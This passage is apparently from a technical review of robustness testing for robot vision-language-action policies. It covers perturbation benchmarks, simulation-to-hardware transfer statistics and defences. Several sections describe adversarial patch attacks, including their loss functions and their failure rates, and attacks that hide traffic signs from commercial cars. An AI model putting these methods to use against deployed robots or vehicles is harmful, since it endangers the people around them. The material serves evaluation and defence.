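Swinging a camera 75 degrees around a scene is a much bigger change than repainting a wall, and a different choice of ranges could reverse the ranking of lighting and camera changes. The results therefore don't show that policies are inherently more robust to one than the other. *RoboSeed* likewise cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so comparing them does not establish a cause. The benchmark also runs each altered version only once, so it can measure a factor's average effect but cannot identify which individual scenes a policy reliably fails.

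Comparing policies under the same changes is more informative. X-VLA performs best with new starting poses but poorly with new camera positions. It outputs absolute hand poses, so a different start need not change the target pose, whereas a new camera position changes how the image relates to that target. This explanation fits X-VLA's resistance to a miscalibrated arm in the tests by Cui and colleagues, although X-VLA differs from the other models in more ways than this.

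A change to a model can also help with one factor but barely with another. The method in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raised success under camera changes from 80.2% to 88.4%, but raised success under changes to the robot's starting state by only 0.3 percentage points, so the two weaknesses probably have different causes.

A low score can also come from the test set-up. The table in *ΔWAM* includes two runs of π0, which scored 53.6% and 69.4% overall. Under camera changes, their success rates were 13.8% and 61.0%. That difference is larger than many differences between models, so anyone diagnosing a weakness should first check that it recurs with another copy of the model and another evaluation program.

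Testing one factor at a time also misses interactions. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate in the normal scene, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. The measure of interaction that Fei and colleagues use simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2} .$$

Say the normal success rate is 100%, and two changes reduce it to 80% and 70% when applied separately. If their effects are independent, applying both gives a success rate of 56%, and $\Delta$ is zero. For pairs drawn from six changes to OpenVLA-OFT's tasks, $\Delta$ was consistently negative, so combined changes did more harm than the separate results would predict.

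### Remembered positions and ignored instructions

Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into added objects and moved targets. Added objects lowered the success rates of five policies only slightly, while moved targets lowered them sharply. The researchers conclude that policies memorise where the target was instead of recognising it. The small average effect of added objects doesn't rule out the blind spots, because an object can be harmless in most places but harmful in a few.

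*E0.5* has a similar weakness despite its high score on LIBERO-Plus. In its developers' tests on LIBERO-PRO, which makes larger changes to the tasks, it succeeded in 83.5% of rollouts with substituted objects but only 23.1% with changed positions. A program that blends actions from stored demonstrations can score above 80% on a sample of LIBERO-Plus, so a high score there does not rule out memorisation.

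A drop in success after the target moves is still ambiguous, since the new position may be harder to reach. The gripper's path is better evidence. In tests on a physical arm, a policy that Zhao and colleagues had trained in simulation often moved to the same empty area beside the bowl it should have grasped. They attribute this to memorised spatial patterns, but a constant camera error could produce the same misses if the bowl stayed in place. Moving the bowl would distinguish the two explanations, because the gripper would return to the same area if it had memorised the destination, whereas with a camera error its destination would shift with the bowl.

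The evidence that policies ignore instructions is stronger. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate barely changed on the Object suite but dropped on the Long suite, where tasks have several stages. The policy can evidently infer many tasks from the scene alone.

They then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robot usually still carried out the original task. *E0.5* succeeded in 94.4% of rollouts when only the wording changed, but in 22.2% when the task changed. A policy can therefore succeed with reworded instructions either because it interprets the new wording correctly or because wording has little effect on its actions.

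### The view close to the target

A wrist camera gives the policy a close view of the object it is about to grasp. Fei and colleagues tested how much policies depend on this view by replacing camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when the wrist and overview images were both black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts when only the overview images were black.

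LIBERO-Plus also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT that has only the overview camera. Under camera changes, it succeeded in 10.4% of rollouts, compared with 56.4% for the version with a wrist camera. Under image noise, the rates were 49.9% and 75.8%. The wrist camera helps partly because the camera changes do not affect it.

These results show that the close view matters, but not which part of it the policy uses, which could be the object's colour, its outline or its distance from the fingers. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that their adversarial patch did more harm under the target than elsewhere on the table, but this doesn't identify the feature either. Reliance on appearance near the target is therefore a plausible failure mode, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. A direct test would change the target's colours and shape separately.

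### Mistaking a patch for the arm

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, offer a different explanation for the patches that look like robot joints: a policy has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that resembles an arm gives it a false starting point. They designed an attack around this idea, with the loss

$$L = \frac{\sum_j W_j \cos(z'_j, z_j)}{\sum_j W_j} + \lambda L_{\text{arm}} .$$

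The vectors $z_j$ and $z'_j$ are the model's features for image region $j$ without and with the patch. Minimising the first term changes the features, especially in regions that receive the most attention, where the weight $W_j$ is up to three times as large. The second term makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm. Its target alternates between words, such as "robot" and "claw", and the average features of the real arm in the image.

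The team computed the patch on the OpenVLA model for the Spatial suite and tested it on twelve models. As controls, they used random noise and an ordinary picture of a robot arm. The failure rates below are averages over the models for the four suites:

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Picture of an arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
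| UADA, three shifts | 97.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% |

The attack transfers far better to UniVLA than the older attack does. The unoptimised picture tests the explanation better, because it contains an arm but no adversarial pattern. It clearly disturbs OpenVLA, especially on the Spatial suite, where 66.2% of rollouts fail with the picture, compared with 26.8% with noise. It has little effect on UniVLA and none beyond chance on CronusVLA, which uses several past images. This suggests that the three policies don't depend equally on recognising the robot's arm.

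Random noise is also an imperfect control for a picture. Even ordinary pictures made OpenVLA fail more often in the tests by Han, Yao and colleagues, so some of the harm may come from any recognisable image. Testing a picture of a kettle in the same place would help to separate that harm from the effect of the particular picture being studied.

Fu and colleagues use attention to find the arm, but their maps also highlight the target object, so the attack may work partly by disrupting the target's features through the first term of the loss. Removing that term made the attack almost ineffective, whereas removing either form of arm imitation weakened it less. These results support the claim that arm-like images affect OpenVLA, but they do not yet establish a general failure mode.

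Their comparison may also understate how effective the older attack, UADA, is. With patches from real-world recordings, UADA made about 36% of OpenVLA's rollouts fail in their tests, compared with 100% in the original paper.

### Small offsets before a grasp

Small offsets should make precise steps fail but not coarse ones. For example, a gripper that opens to 8 cm has 1 cm of clearance on each side of a can 6 cm wide. A 2 cm offset does no harm while the hand crosses the table, but just before the grasp it puts a finger on top of the can.

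Several results fit this idea. A table a few centimetres too high or low caused most grasps to fail in the RoboART tests, and 2 cm of position noise in the controller halved OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Spatial suite. In *LIBERO-MOR*, GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell from 59.5% with weak noise in the hand's pose to 33.5% with medium noise and 16.5% with strong noise. Noise in the joint readings had little effect, with success rates of 66.0%, 60.0% and 60.5% at the same three strengths. Guo, Wu and colleagues compared 17 disturbances of actions, observations, environments and instructions in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, and found that policies were most fragile to disturbed actions.

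All of these disturbances can affect the whole rollout, so they can't show that the precise steps are the weak point. Testing that would require applying the same brief offset once in free motion and once just before the fingers close. If the explanation is right, the arm should recover from the early offset and fail after the late one.

### From an attack to its cause

An optimiser searches for any input that increases its loss. The resulting patch may contain a feature that the policy uses in normal operation, be unlike anything in the training images, or both. In the linear controller, the worst patch acts through the same weights that normally steer the robot, but its pattern doesn't occur in any real scene.

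A first check is to test the policy with a natural version of the suspected feature, such as the picture of an arm. If this also disturbs the policy, and an equally realistic picture of something else does not, the policy probably uses the feature. If only the optimised pattern disturbs the policy, its resemblance to an arm may be a side effect.

The tester can also remove the feature, in which case a success is more informative than a failure. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with a blank instruction, so it did not need the instruction for those tasks. A failure with a black camera image is ambiguous, because the policy may have needed the image or may have reacted badly to an image that never occurs in training. SmolVLA's failure on almost every task with greyscale images is ambiguous for the same reason.

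Replacing one ordinary value with another avoids this problem. The tomato sauce was already on the table, and the new instruction had the same form as the old, so neither input looked strange. The hypothesis also predicted a specific mistake, reaching for the soup, which the robot usually made.

Fu and colleagues' explanation allows a similar test. If the cup is 5 cm to the left of the robot's hand and an arm-like patch is 10 cm to the left, a policy that mistakes the patch for the hand should move right, because the cup is to the right of the patch. If the patch is instead 10 cm to the right of the hand, the policy should move left. Failure rates alone can't confirm the explanation, because they would also rise if the patch disrupted the policy in some other way.

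Transfer between models is weaker evidence. A patch that works on several models may contain a feature they all use, but models with similar image encoders or training data can also respond the same way to a strange input.

Failures from environment searches need the same follow-up. The search over object shapes by Goel and colleagues can return a deformed bowl that the gripper drops, but the cause of the drop is unclear because the rim, height and curvature may all have changed. The tester can undo these changes one at a time and run the policy repeatedly after each. If restoring only the rim makes the grasps succeed again, the tester can then put the altered rim on an otherwise normal bowl. If the gripper drops that bowl too, the altered rim is enough to cause the failure; otherwise, the failure depends on a combination of changes.

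## Transfer from simulation to physical robots

Undoing shape changes one at a time can show why a simulated gripper drops a deformed bowl, but not whether a real gripper would drop a real bowl of the same shape. A simulator can produce false alarms, which are failures that occur only in simulation and waste the tester's time. It can also miss failures, so that the simulated robot succeeds in a scene where the physical robot fails. Missed failures stay hidden until the robot is in use.

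Precision measures how rare false alarms are, and recall measures how rare missed failures are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{failures in both}}{\text{failures in simulation}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{failures in both}}{\text{failures on the robot}} .$$

Suppose 20 of 100 scenes cause a failure in simulation, 30 cause one on the robot, and 15 do both. As a predictor of robot failures, the simulation has 75% precision and 50% recall. To measure precision, a tester only has to repeat the simulated failures on the robot. Measuring recall also requires robot trials in scenes that caused no failure in simulation, and most hardware tests leave those out.

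In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues tested a self-driving car that ran Baidu's Apollo software. They simulated many encounters with a pedestrian on a digital copy of a test track, and staged some of the safe and unsafe ones on the real track with a dummy. The car behaved unsafely in 62.5% of the track runs that had been unsafe in simulation, and safely in 93.3% of those that had been safe. Both rates are rough because there were few track runs.

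### Sixty noise patterns on a LeoRover

Sohail and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 60 of the 600 noise patterns that their full search method produced, of which 30 had driven the simulated rover off its track and 30 had not. The 30 failures included quick and slow ones, and the other 30 patterns ranged from small to large. The noise sits at fixed positions in the camera image, so these trials don't test whether the patterns work when printed. After each battery recharge, the rover had to complete two normal laps before the trials continued, so a weak battery is unlikely to have caused the failures.

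Each pattern ran once on the robot but twice in the simulator. The team compared the physical run with both simulated runs, which gives 120 comparisons from 60 trials. They also report that 27 patterns failed in both environments. If these 27 belong to the 30 that the team picked as failures, the totals determine the rest of a table that counts each pattern once:

| Outcome | Simulated runs | Patterns |
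|---|---|---|
| Failed in both | 58 | 27 |
| Failed only in simulation | 3 | 3 |
| Failed only on the robot | 28 | 16 |
| Failed in neither | 31 | 14 |
| Precision | 95% | 90% |
| Recall | 67% | 63% |

The two columns are consistent if seven patterns failed in only one of their two simulated runs. The patterns column better reflects the uncertainty, because comparisons that share a physical run are not independent. A precision of 27 out of 30 has a 95% interval of 74% to 97%.

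The physical rover failed with 43 of the 60 patterns, or 72%. Picking patterns from this set at random, without using the simulator, would therefore give a precision of 72%.

The choice of 30 simulated failures and 30 simulated successes doesn't affect precision, which depends only on the simulated failures, but it does affect recall. Let $q$ be the share of patterns that fail in simulation, $P$ the precision, and $M$ the share of simulated successes that fail on the robot. Then

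$$\text{recall} = \frac{qP}{qP + (1-q)M} .$$

Here $P$ is 0.90 and $M$ is 16/30, or 0.53. With $q = 0.5$, recall is 63%. In the full set of 600 patterns, about 70% failed in simulation, which would raise recall to 80%. If only 10% had failed in simulation, the same $P$ and $M$ would give a recall of 16%. The published 0.67 therefore depends on the mix of patterns that the team chose. $M$ is more informative because it shows that about half of the patterns that looked harmless in simulation sent the physical rover off the track. In ordinary scenes $M$ would probably be much lower, because the search selected all these patterns for their effect on the steering.

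Sohail and colleagues suggest sensor noise, friction, lighting and camera behaviour as possible causes of the missed failures. The different track shapes are a simpler possible cause. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, so the rover had less room to recover. The definition of failure also differed. In simulation, the rover failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the track. On hardware, both front wheels had to cross the line and the line had to disappear from the camera's view. Simulating the U-shaped track would show how many of the 16 missed failures come from the simulator itself. Fremont's team, whose simulated and physical tracks matched, found few missed failures and more false alarms.

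For patterns that failed in both environments, the simulated and physical times to failure had a correlation of 0.617. The reported significance treats the 58 comparisons as independent. If the sample size is instead taken as the 27 patterns, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.31 to 0.81, so the relationship is real but could be weak or strong. At 0.617, the simulated time accounts for 38% of the variation in the physical time, which is enough to decide which patterns to try first but too little to predict when the rover will leave the track.

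### Printed plugs, bottles and screwdrivers

Goel and colleagues printed two of the deformed USB plugs from their shape search and had an xArm 6 robot insert each one 40 times. The table gives success rates, with 95% intervals for the physical ones:

| Plug | Simulation | Robot | Interval for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 90% | 77–96% |
| First deformed shape | 25% | 22.5% | 12–38% |
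| Second deformed shape | 45% | 55% | 40–69% |

Chance cannot explain the drops from 90% to 22.5% and 55%. The simulated rates for the deformed plugs lie within the intervals for the physical rates, but those intervals are 26 and 29 points wide, so the simulator could be off by 10 points or more without the test detecting it.

The set-up also removed several common sources of error. This policy uses no camera, so differences between simulated and real images could not affect it. The team printed the same simplified geometry that the simulator used, drew the plug's starting positions from the range used in training, and rescaled the policy's commands to suit the real arm. They warn that other tasks and objects may not transfer as well, because the simulator approximates contact and friction.

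In the grasping test, a Franka arm used images from a depth camera to grasp printed objects, with 20 trials per object. Success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. The team printed the original objects in the same plastic, so the material cannot explain the drop.

All four deformed shapes caused failures on hardware, but a sample this small is compatible with a precision as low as 47%. Recall is unknown because the team did not print any deformed shapes that the policy had handled well in simulation.

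### Printed patches and textured objects

Physical tests of adversarial patches are usually much smaller than simulated ones. Lu and colleagues tested their UPA-RFAS patch on a physical robot on three tasks, with three runs of each. The robot failed all nine runs, wherever the patch lay, but with so few runs its true success rate could still be as high as 28%. The trials compared the patch with clean runs but not with a random patch, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern. Liu and colleagues printed both versions of their OAPA patch and report that each disrupted a physical robot's tasks, but their main text gives no success rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

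Lu and colleagues give several reasons why attacks should be harder on physical robots. Real scenes contain more clutter, noise and motion blur, and perspective distorts the patch more. The robot also smooths its path, which can partly compensate for a wrong command. They use these reasons to explain why patches computed from real-world recordings did less damage than patches computed from simulated ones. However, both sets of patches were tested in the simulator, so a real arm's smoothing cannot explain the difference.

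Smoothing also helps little against a patch that stays in view. If the controller moves its target a fifth of the way towards each new command, and the patch shifts every command 5 cm to the side, the target is 4.5 cm off after ten steps.

Lee and colleagues, who optimised textures to attract a gripper, provide the best numbers for printed attacks. A Fetch robot with a wrist camera had to reach a soup can in one setting and a cube-shaped object in another, with an adversarial cube or cylinder nearby. Each combination had 30 trials, made up of six object positions and five starting poses of the hand:

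| Target and adversarial object | Missed target, simulation | Missed target, robot | Drawn to object, simulation | Drawn to object, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can, cube | 80.6% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| Soup can, cylinder | 84.6% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| Cube-shaped target, cube | 83.0% | 60.0% | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| Cube-shaped target, cylinder | 85.4% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 53.3% |

With 30 trials, the margin of error is about 16 to 18 points, so the attack may be as strong on hardware as in simulation when the target is the soup can. With the cube-shaped target, it is clearly weaker on hardware, by more than 20 points on both measures. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to lighting, shadows and print quality, but these should affect the tests with both targets, so something about the cube-shaped target or its surroundings probably matters too.

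The share of trials in which the gripper went to the adversarial object is the more reliable measure. A physical robot sometimes misses its target without any attack, and the comparison does not include trials with an ordinary cube or cylinder. The team counted the gripper as having gone to the adversarial object if it ended within 10 cm of it, and an accidental miss would rarely end that close.

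### Printing, light, contact and delay

A camera records the printed colour multiplied by the light in the room and by its own sensitivity, then adjusts the exposure and white balance, so the recorded colours differ from those in the attacker's file. In the linear controller, a patch on a grey background shifted the command by 0.1 if its pixels were fully black or white. If print and light reproduce only 60% of that contrast, the shift is 0.06.

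Motion blur can weaken the patch more. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, one pixel covers 1 mm at a distance of 60 cm. If the camera moves sideways at 30 cm per second with an exposure of 20 milliseconds, each point smears across six pixels. If neighbouring network weights have unrelated signs, this averaging reduces the patch's effect from 0.1 to about 0.017. Blur weakens coarser patterns less, but they can't match the network's weights as closely.

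Lee and colleagues varied the lighting while they optimised their textures. Under five steady dim or bright settings, the robot missed its target in 60% to 73% of trials. The rate was 50% when an LED monitor cast light that changed during each run. Photographing a printed patch under one lamp would not reveal this difference.

Contact errors matter most when a grasp barely holds. Two fingers that each press with force $F$ can hold an object of mass $m$ if

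$$2\mu F \ge mg ,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 6 newtons per finger, a 500 g bottle needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.41. If the simulator assumes 0.5 and the real value is 0.35, the simulated grasp holds and the real bottle slips. A 200 g can needs only 0.16, so the same error makes no difference. A tester can look for such borderline cases by repeating a simulated run with several plausible friction values. If the outcome stays the same throughout, it is more likely to hold on the robot.

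Delay mostly produces missed failures. Many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, but a real arm keeps moving. Suppose the policy corrects a share $k$ of the error that it saw $d$ steps earlier:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\, e_{t-d} .$$

With $k = 0.5$ and no delay, the error halves at every step. With a delay of two steps, the arm swings back and forth but settles. With a delay of three steps, which is 150 milliseconds at 20 steps per second, each swing is larger than the last. A policy that corrects only a fifth of the error at each step recovers more slowly in simulation, but it is less fragile on hardware because it stays stable up to a delay of seven steps.

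### Commercial cars that remember a sign

A test can reproduce the camera, the light and the physics and still leave out part of the system. Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, and only 2 of 30 combinations worked.

None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them. On the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt versions succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. The attacks are therefore unlikely to have failed on real cars because they were rebuilt badly. Published rates of transfer between detectors were also poor predictors of success on real cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, never worked on any car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs.

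To test whether the cars remember signs, the researchers stopped each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models reacted in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

The memory that makes a real sign hard to hide also makes a false one easy to invent, because a single false detection is enough. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, then

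$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

If an attack has a $p = 0.5$ chance of success at each of ten moments, it hides a real sign 0.1% of the time but makes the car register a false sign 99.9% of the time. Averaging over single frames would give 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

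Memory does not fully explain these results, though, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Poor transfer between models probably also contributed, since the attackers had no access to the cars' detectors.

The tests may also understate the risk on the road. For safety, the cars drove at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres from the sign, which gave them 22 seconds to detect it. At 30 miles per hour they would have less than 4 seconds, so a hiding attack would have to work for far less time. Each combination had only three runs, so an attack that failed in all three could still work up to 63% of the time.

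Robot arms can have similar parts around the policy, such as an object tracker or a controller that stops the arm when it meets unexpected resistance. Attacks on the policy alone, including nearly all those on LIBERO, don't show how such parts would change the outcome.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A tester who knows that the simulator is biased can still use it to estimate how often the physical robot fails. The method is to simulate many scenes, repeat a random sample of them on the robot, and add the average difference. Let $S$ be 1 if the simulated run fails and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the physical run. With $N$ simulated scenes, of which $n$ also have a physical run, the estimate is

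$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - S_i) .$$

The estimate is correct on average, however wrong the simulator is, as long as the $n$ scenes are a random sample. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general version in 2023 called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose 20% of 2,000 scenes fail in simulation, and the tester repeats 50 of the 2,000 on the robot. Of these 50, 15 fail on the robot and 12 in simulation, including 10 that fail in both. The failure rate in the sample is 6 points higher on the robot (30% against 24%), so the estimated robot failure rate for all 2,000 scenes is 20% + 6 points, or 26%. This is lower than the 30% measured on the robot because the sample happened to be slightly harder than average, with 24% of its scenes failing in simulation compared with 20% overall.

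The uncertainty comes mainly from scenes in which simulation and robot disagree:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-S)}{n} .$$

In the example, adding simulator results to the 50 physical trials reduces the margin of error from 13 points to about 10. Without the simulator, the tester would need about 70 physical trials to get the same precision.

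If simulation and robot disagree often, the correction can be noisier than an estimate from the physical trials alone. The tester can prevent this by giving the simulated results less weight. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated scenes, each physical trial is as informative as $1/(1-r^2)$ physical trials used without simulation, where $r$ is the correlation between $S$ and $Y$. In the 120 LeoRover comparisons, $r$ is 0.53, so each trial would be as informative as about 1.4. The simulator would therefore save less than a third of the physical trials despite its precision of 95%, because it misses many failures.

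The LeoRover sample was not random, but the tester can correct for that by weighting the two groups. About 70% of the 600 patterns failed in simulation, and 90% of the simulated failures in the sample also occurred on the robot, as did failures with 53% of the patterns that had seemed safe. The estimated share of all 600 patterns that would make the physical rover fail is

$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.53 = 0.79 ,$$

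with a margin of error of about 9 points. Sixty physical trials thus raise the simulator's estimate from 70% to 79%. The result is approximate, because the team deliberately picked the quickest and slowest failures and did not sample each group at random.

The same weighting applies when choosing scenes for physical trials. If only 1% of scenes fail in simulation, the other 99% dominate the estimate, so most trials should go to scenes that looked safe. Even if the robot succeeds in 50 random scenes that looked safe in simulation, its true failure rate in such scenes could be almost 6%.

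## Retraining and defences

Once a failure has recurred on the physical robot, an engineer can retrain the policy or add a defence around the policy. Both can look more effective than they are, because a policy that handles every failure found so far may still fail in many similar cases.

### Adversarial training and its shortcut

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training loop. For camera images $x$ with correct actions $a$, it looks for weights $w$ that solve

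$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\pi_w(x+\delta),\, a)\right].$$

The inner maximisation finds the change $\delta$ that most increases the current policy's error, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Since the worst change depends on the weights, the program has to repeat the attack after every update. With ten gradient steps per attack, training takes about eleven times as long. Using an environment search as the inner step would take far more compute, since one search can require thousands of rollouts.

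Searching once and then fine-tuning the policy on the failures found takes less computation, but it can leave the policy vulnerable to similar attacks. Suppose a patch covering 200 pixels shifts the linear controller's command by 0.1, and an engineer retrains the controller until this patch has no effect. The smallest weight change that achieves this sets the weights of those 200 pixels to zero. The other weights stay the same, so a new patch next to the first still shifts the command by 0.1.

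A fair test is to rerun the search on the repaired policy with the same budget. If the search finds equally severe failures just as quickly, the repair fixed only the cases already found.

### Practising on the failing shapes

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned their plug-insertion policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises and learns from its successes and failures. They trained one policy on each of two deformed plugs, and a third policy, which receives a 3D point cloud, on five deformed plugs together. All three also practised with the normal plug. The table gives success rates before and after:

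| Practised on | Deformed plug, simulation | Deformed plug, robot | Normal plug, simulation | Normal plug, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shape | 25.0% → 87.8% | 22.5% → 90.0% | 96% → 87.5% | 90% → 85% |
| Second shape | 45.0% → 93.8% | 55.0% → 82.5% | 96% → 96% | 90% → 95% |
| Five shapes, point cloud | 31.3% → 81.3% | – | 86% → 87.3% | – |

The gains on hardware are too large to be due to chance, and they came without further training on the robot. In simulation, however, the first policy got worse at inserting the normal plug, although the paper describes normal performance as preserved.

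The first two policies cannot perceive the plug's shape, so each had to learn one way of inserting that works for both the normal plug and a deformed one. That might also help with other shapes, but the team tested each policy only on shapes it had trained on. They did not test either policy on the other's printed plug, and their main results include no new search.

### Collecting data where the policy is weak

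Majumdar and colleagues used RoboART's predictions to decide where to collect more demonstrations. The three conditions with the lowest predicted success for their hybrid policy were blue light, a blue table background and a changed table height. They collected about 100 demonstrations for each condition, which took around an hour. They then fine-tuned the policy with 20% new data and 80% old data in each training batch, to keep it from forgetting its earlier skills.

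Success rates rose two- to sevenfold in the chosen conditions. The improvement extended to other colours of light and background for which the team had collected no data, where success rates rose two- to fivefold. But changing the light to red is similar to changing it to blue, and these ratios partly reflect low initial success rates. A rise from 10% to 50% is fivefold, while a policy that starts at 60% cannot double its success rate.

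Success in normal conditions also improved, so some of the gain may come from any additional training. A comparison with a policy retrained on 300 extra demonstrations from normal conditions would show how much. The main results include neither this comparison nor a new round of predictions for the repaired policy.

### Learning from the point where a run breaks down

In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) propose failure-boundary learning, which trains a flow-matching policy on its own failures. The policy first learns from 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. It then practises in 128 parallel copies of a simulated workplace, where a program divides each task into stages such as grasping and placing.

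If a run fails, the stage in which it stopped gets a reward $r$ of 0. Each completed stage gets the share of the whole task that the robot achieved. The training label is

$$y = 2r - 1 .$$

Suppose the robot grasps and carries a block but drops it before placing it, and the program counts 60% of the task as done. The completed stages get a label of 0.2 and the failed stage gets −1. The update moves the network's velocities towards those used in stages with positive labels and away from those used in stages with negative labels. If the robot fails with only 20% of the task done, even the completed stages get a label of −0.6.

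The team tested the method on a physical arm with three tasks and 30 runs per task. The unfamiliar conditions combined a new tablecloth and background with dimmer light from one side and random object positions. Average success rates for π0.5 were:

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 67.8% | 52.2% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 56.7% | 41.1% |
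| Practice with a success-or-failure reward (PPO) | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| Failure-boundary learning | 84.4% | 72.2% |

With 90 runs, the margins over PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from practising in simulation, which both methods do. A comparison of reward designs provides better evidence for the stage labels, which led to 72.2% success in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 60.0% for a reward based on distance to the goal.

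Each round of practice uses the updated policy, so training keeps adding new failures. This is closer to adversarial training than fine-tuning on a fixed list of failures. However, the scenes are random, so rare failures may never appear, and Chen and colleagues did not run a dedicated search against the finished policy. RADIUM did search again, sampling new failures for its repaired policies, and is the clearest example of the fair test among the repairs described here.

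### Robustness that discards colour

Fine-tuning can also remove a failure by making the policy ignore useful information. Watanabe and colleagues retrained SmolVLA on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The hue could shift to any point on the colour wheel, so a red ball might appear in any colour while the correct action stayed the same, and colour no longer helped the policy choose an action.

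In simulation, the retrained policy succeeded in 78.8% of rollouts on the Spatial suite under the optimised spotlight, where the original policy had always failed. With greyscale images, the retrained policy succeeded in 80.1% of Spatial rollouts, compared with 79.4% in colour, and in 90.5% of Object rollouts, compared with 89.8%. The policy had evidently stopped using colour and relied on shape and position. LIBERO tasks rarely require telling apart objects that differ only in colour, so this loss did not show up in the success rates.

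A physical arm therefore had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. As a remedy, the team repeated the training without changes in hue, a method they call ChromaGuard. The success rates were:

| Policy and training | Colour matters, normal light | Colour matters, spotlight | Colour irrelevant, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, original | 78.8% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
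| SmolVLA, all colour changes | 48.8% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| SmolVLA, hue fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% | 67.5% |
| π0.5, original | 47.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| π0.5, all colour changes | 40.0% | 47.5% | 77.5% |
| π0.5, hue fixed | 51.3% | 55.0% | 77.5% |

After training with all colour changes, SmolVLA did no better than a policy that guesses the colour and grasps perfectly, and about 90% of its failures involved the wrong ball. Keeping the hue constant solved this for SmolVLA. It barely helped π0.5 in normal light, where the original policy already tended to pick the wrong colour. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's earlier training is the cause.

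The ChromaGuard paper describes its method as a min-max problem but replaces the inner maximisation, which would take too long to solve, with random image changes. The method is therefore closer to ordinary data augmentation than to adversarial training. The paper reports no tests against light that changes during a run or adapts to the robot's behaviour.

### Stabilising attention

Patches are harder to cover with random changes, so several defences train on optimised patches. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) fine-tunes the image encoder with a patch attack in the inner loop. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, argue that the encoder's overall features matter less than attention, the weights the model gives different image regions when it computes an action. Their attack, VASA, optimises a patch to capture most of this attention.

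Their defence starts with two copies of the policy. One stays fixed and sees clean images, while the other sees the same images with a patch. Training adjusts the second copy's encoder until its attention matches the first copy's, both within each frame and in how it shifts from frame to frame. The finished policy runs as fast as before. OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, were:

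| Training | No patch | Random patch | Patch from the 2025 attack | VASA patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (2025) | 26.5% | 27.2% | 66.8% | 96.6% |
| VLAGuard | 23.3% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 25.9% |

VLAGuard barely reduces performance when no patch is present. For the last figure in its row, Yin and Zhang optimised the patch again with gradients from the defended encoder, so the attacker knew the defence. But the attacker still used VASA's loss, which mainly serves to attract attention, and the encoder had been trained to resist that. An attack using a loss on the action itself might get past the defence. A weak attack result can also mean that the optimiser got stuck, as it did for some random seeds in the DRIFT experiments on π0.5.

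On a physical arm, VLAGuard raised average success under attack from 23.0% to 67.4% over five tasks. The trials did not include the defended policy without a patch, so they do not show whether the defence lowers success on hardware when there is no attack. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) also retrains only the encoder and reports lower failure rates than adversarial fine-tuning under strong patch attacks.

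### Checking the camera against the joints

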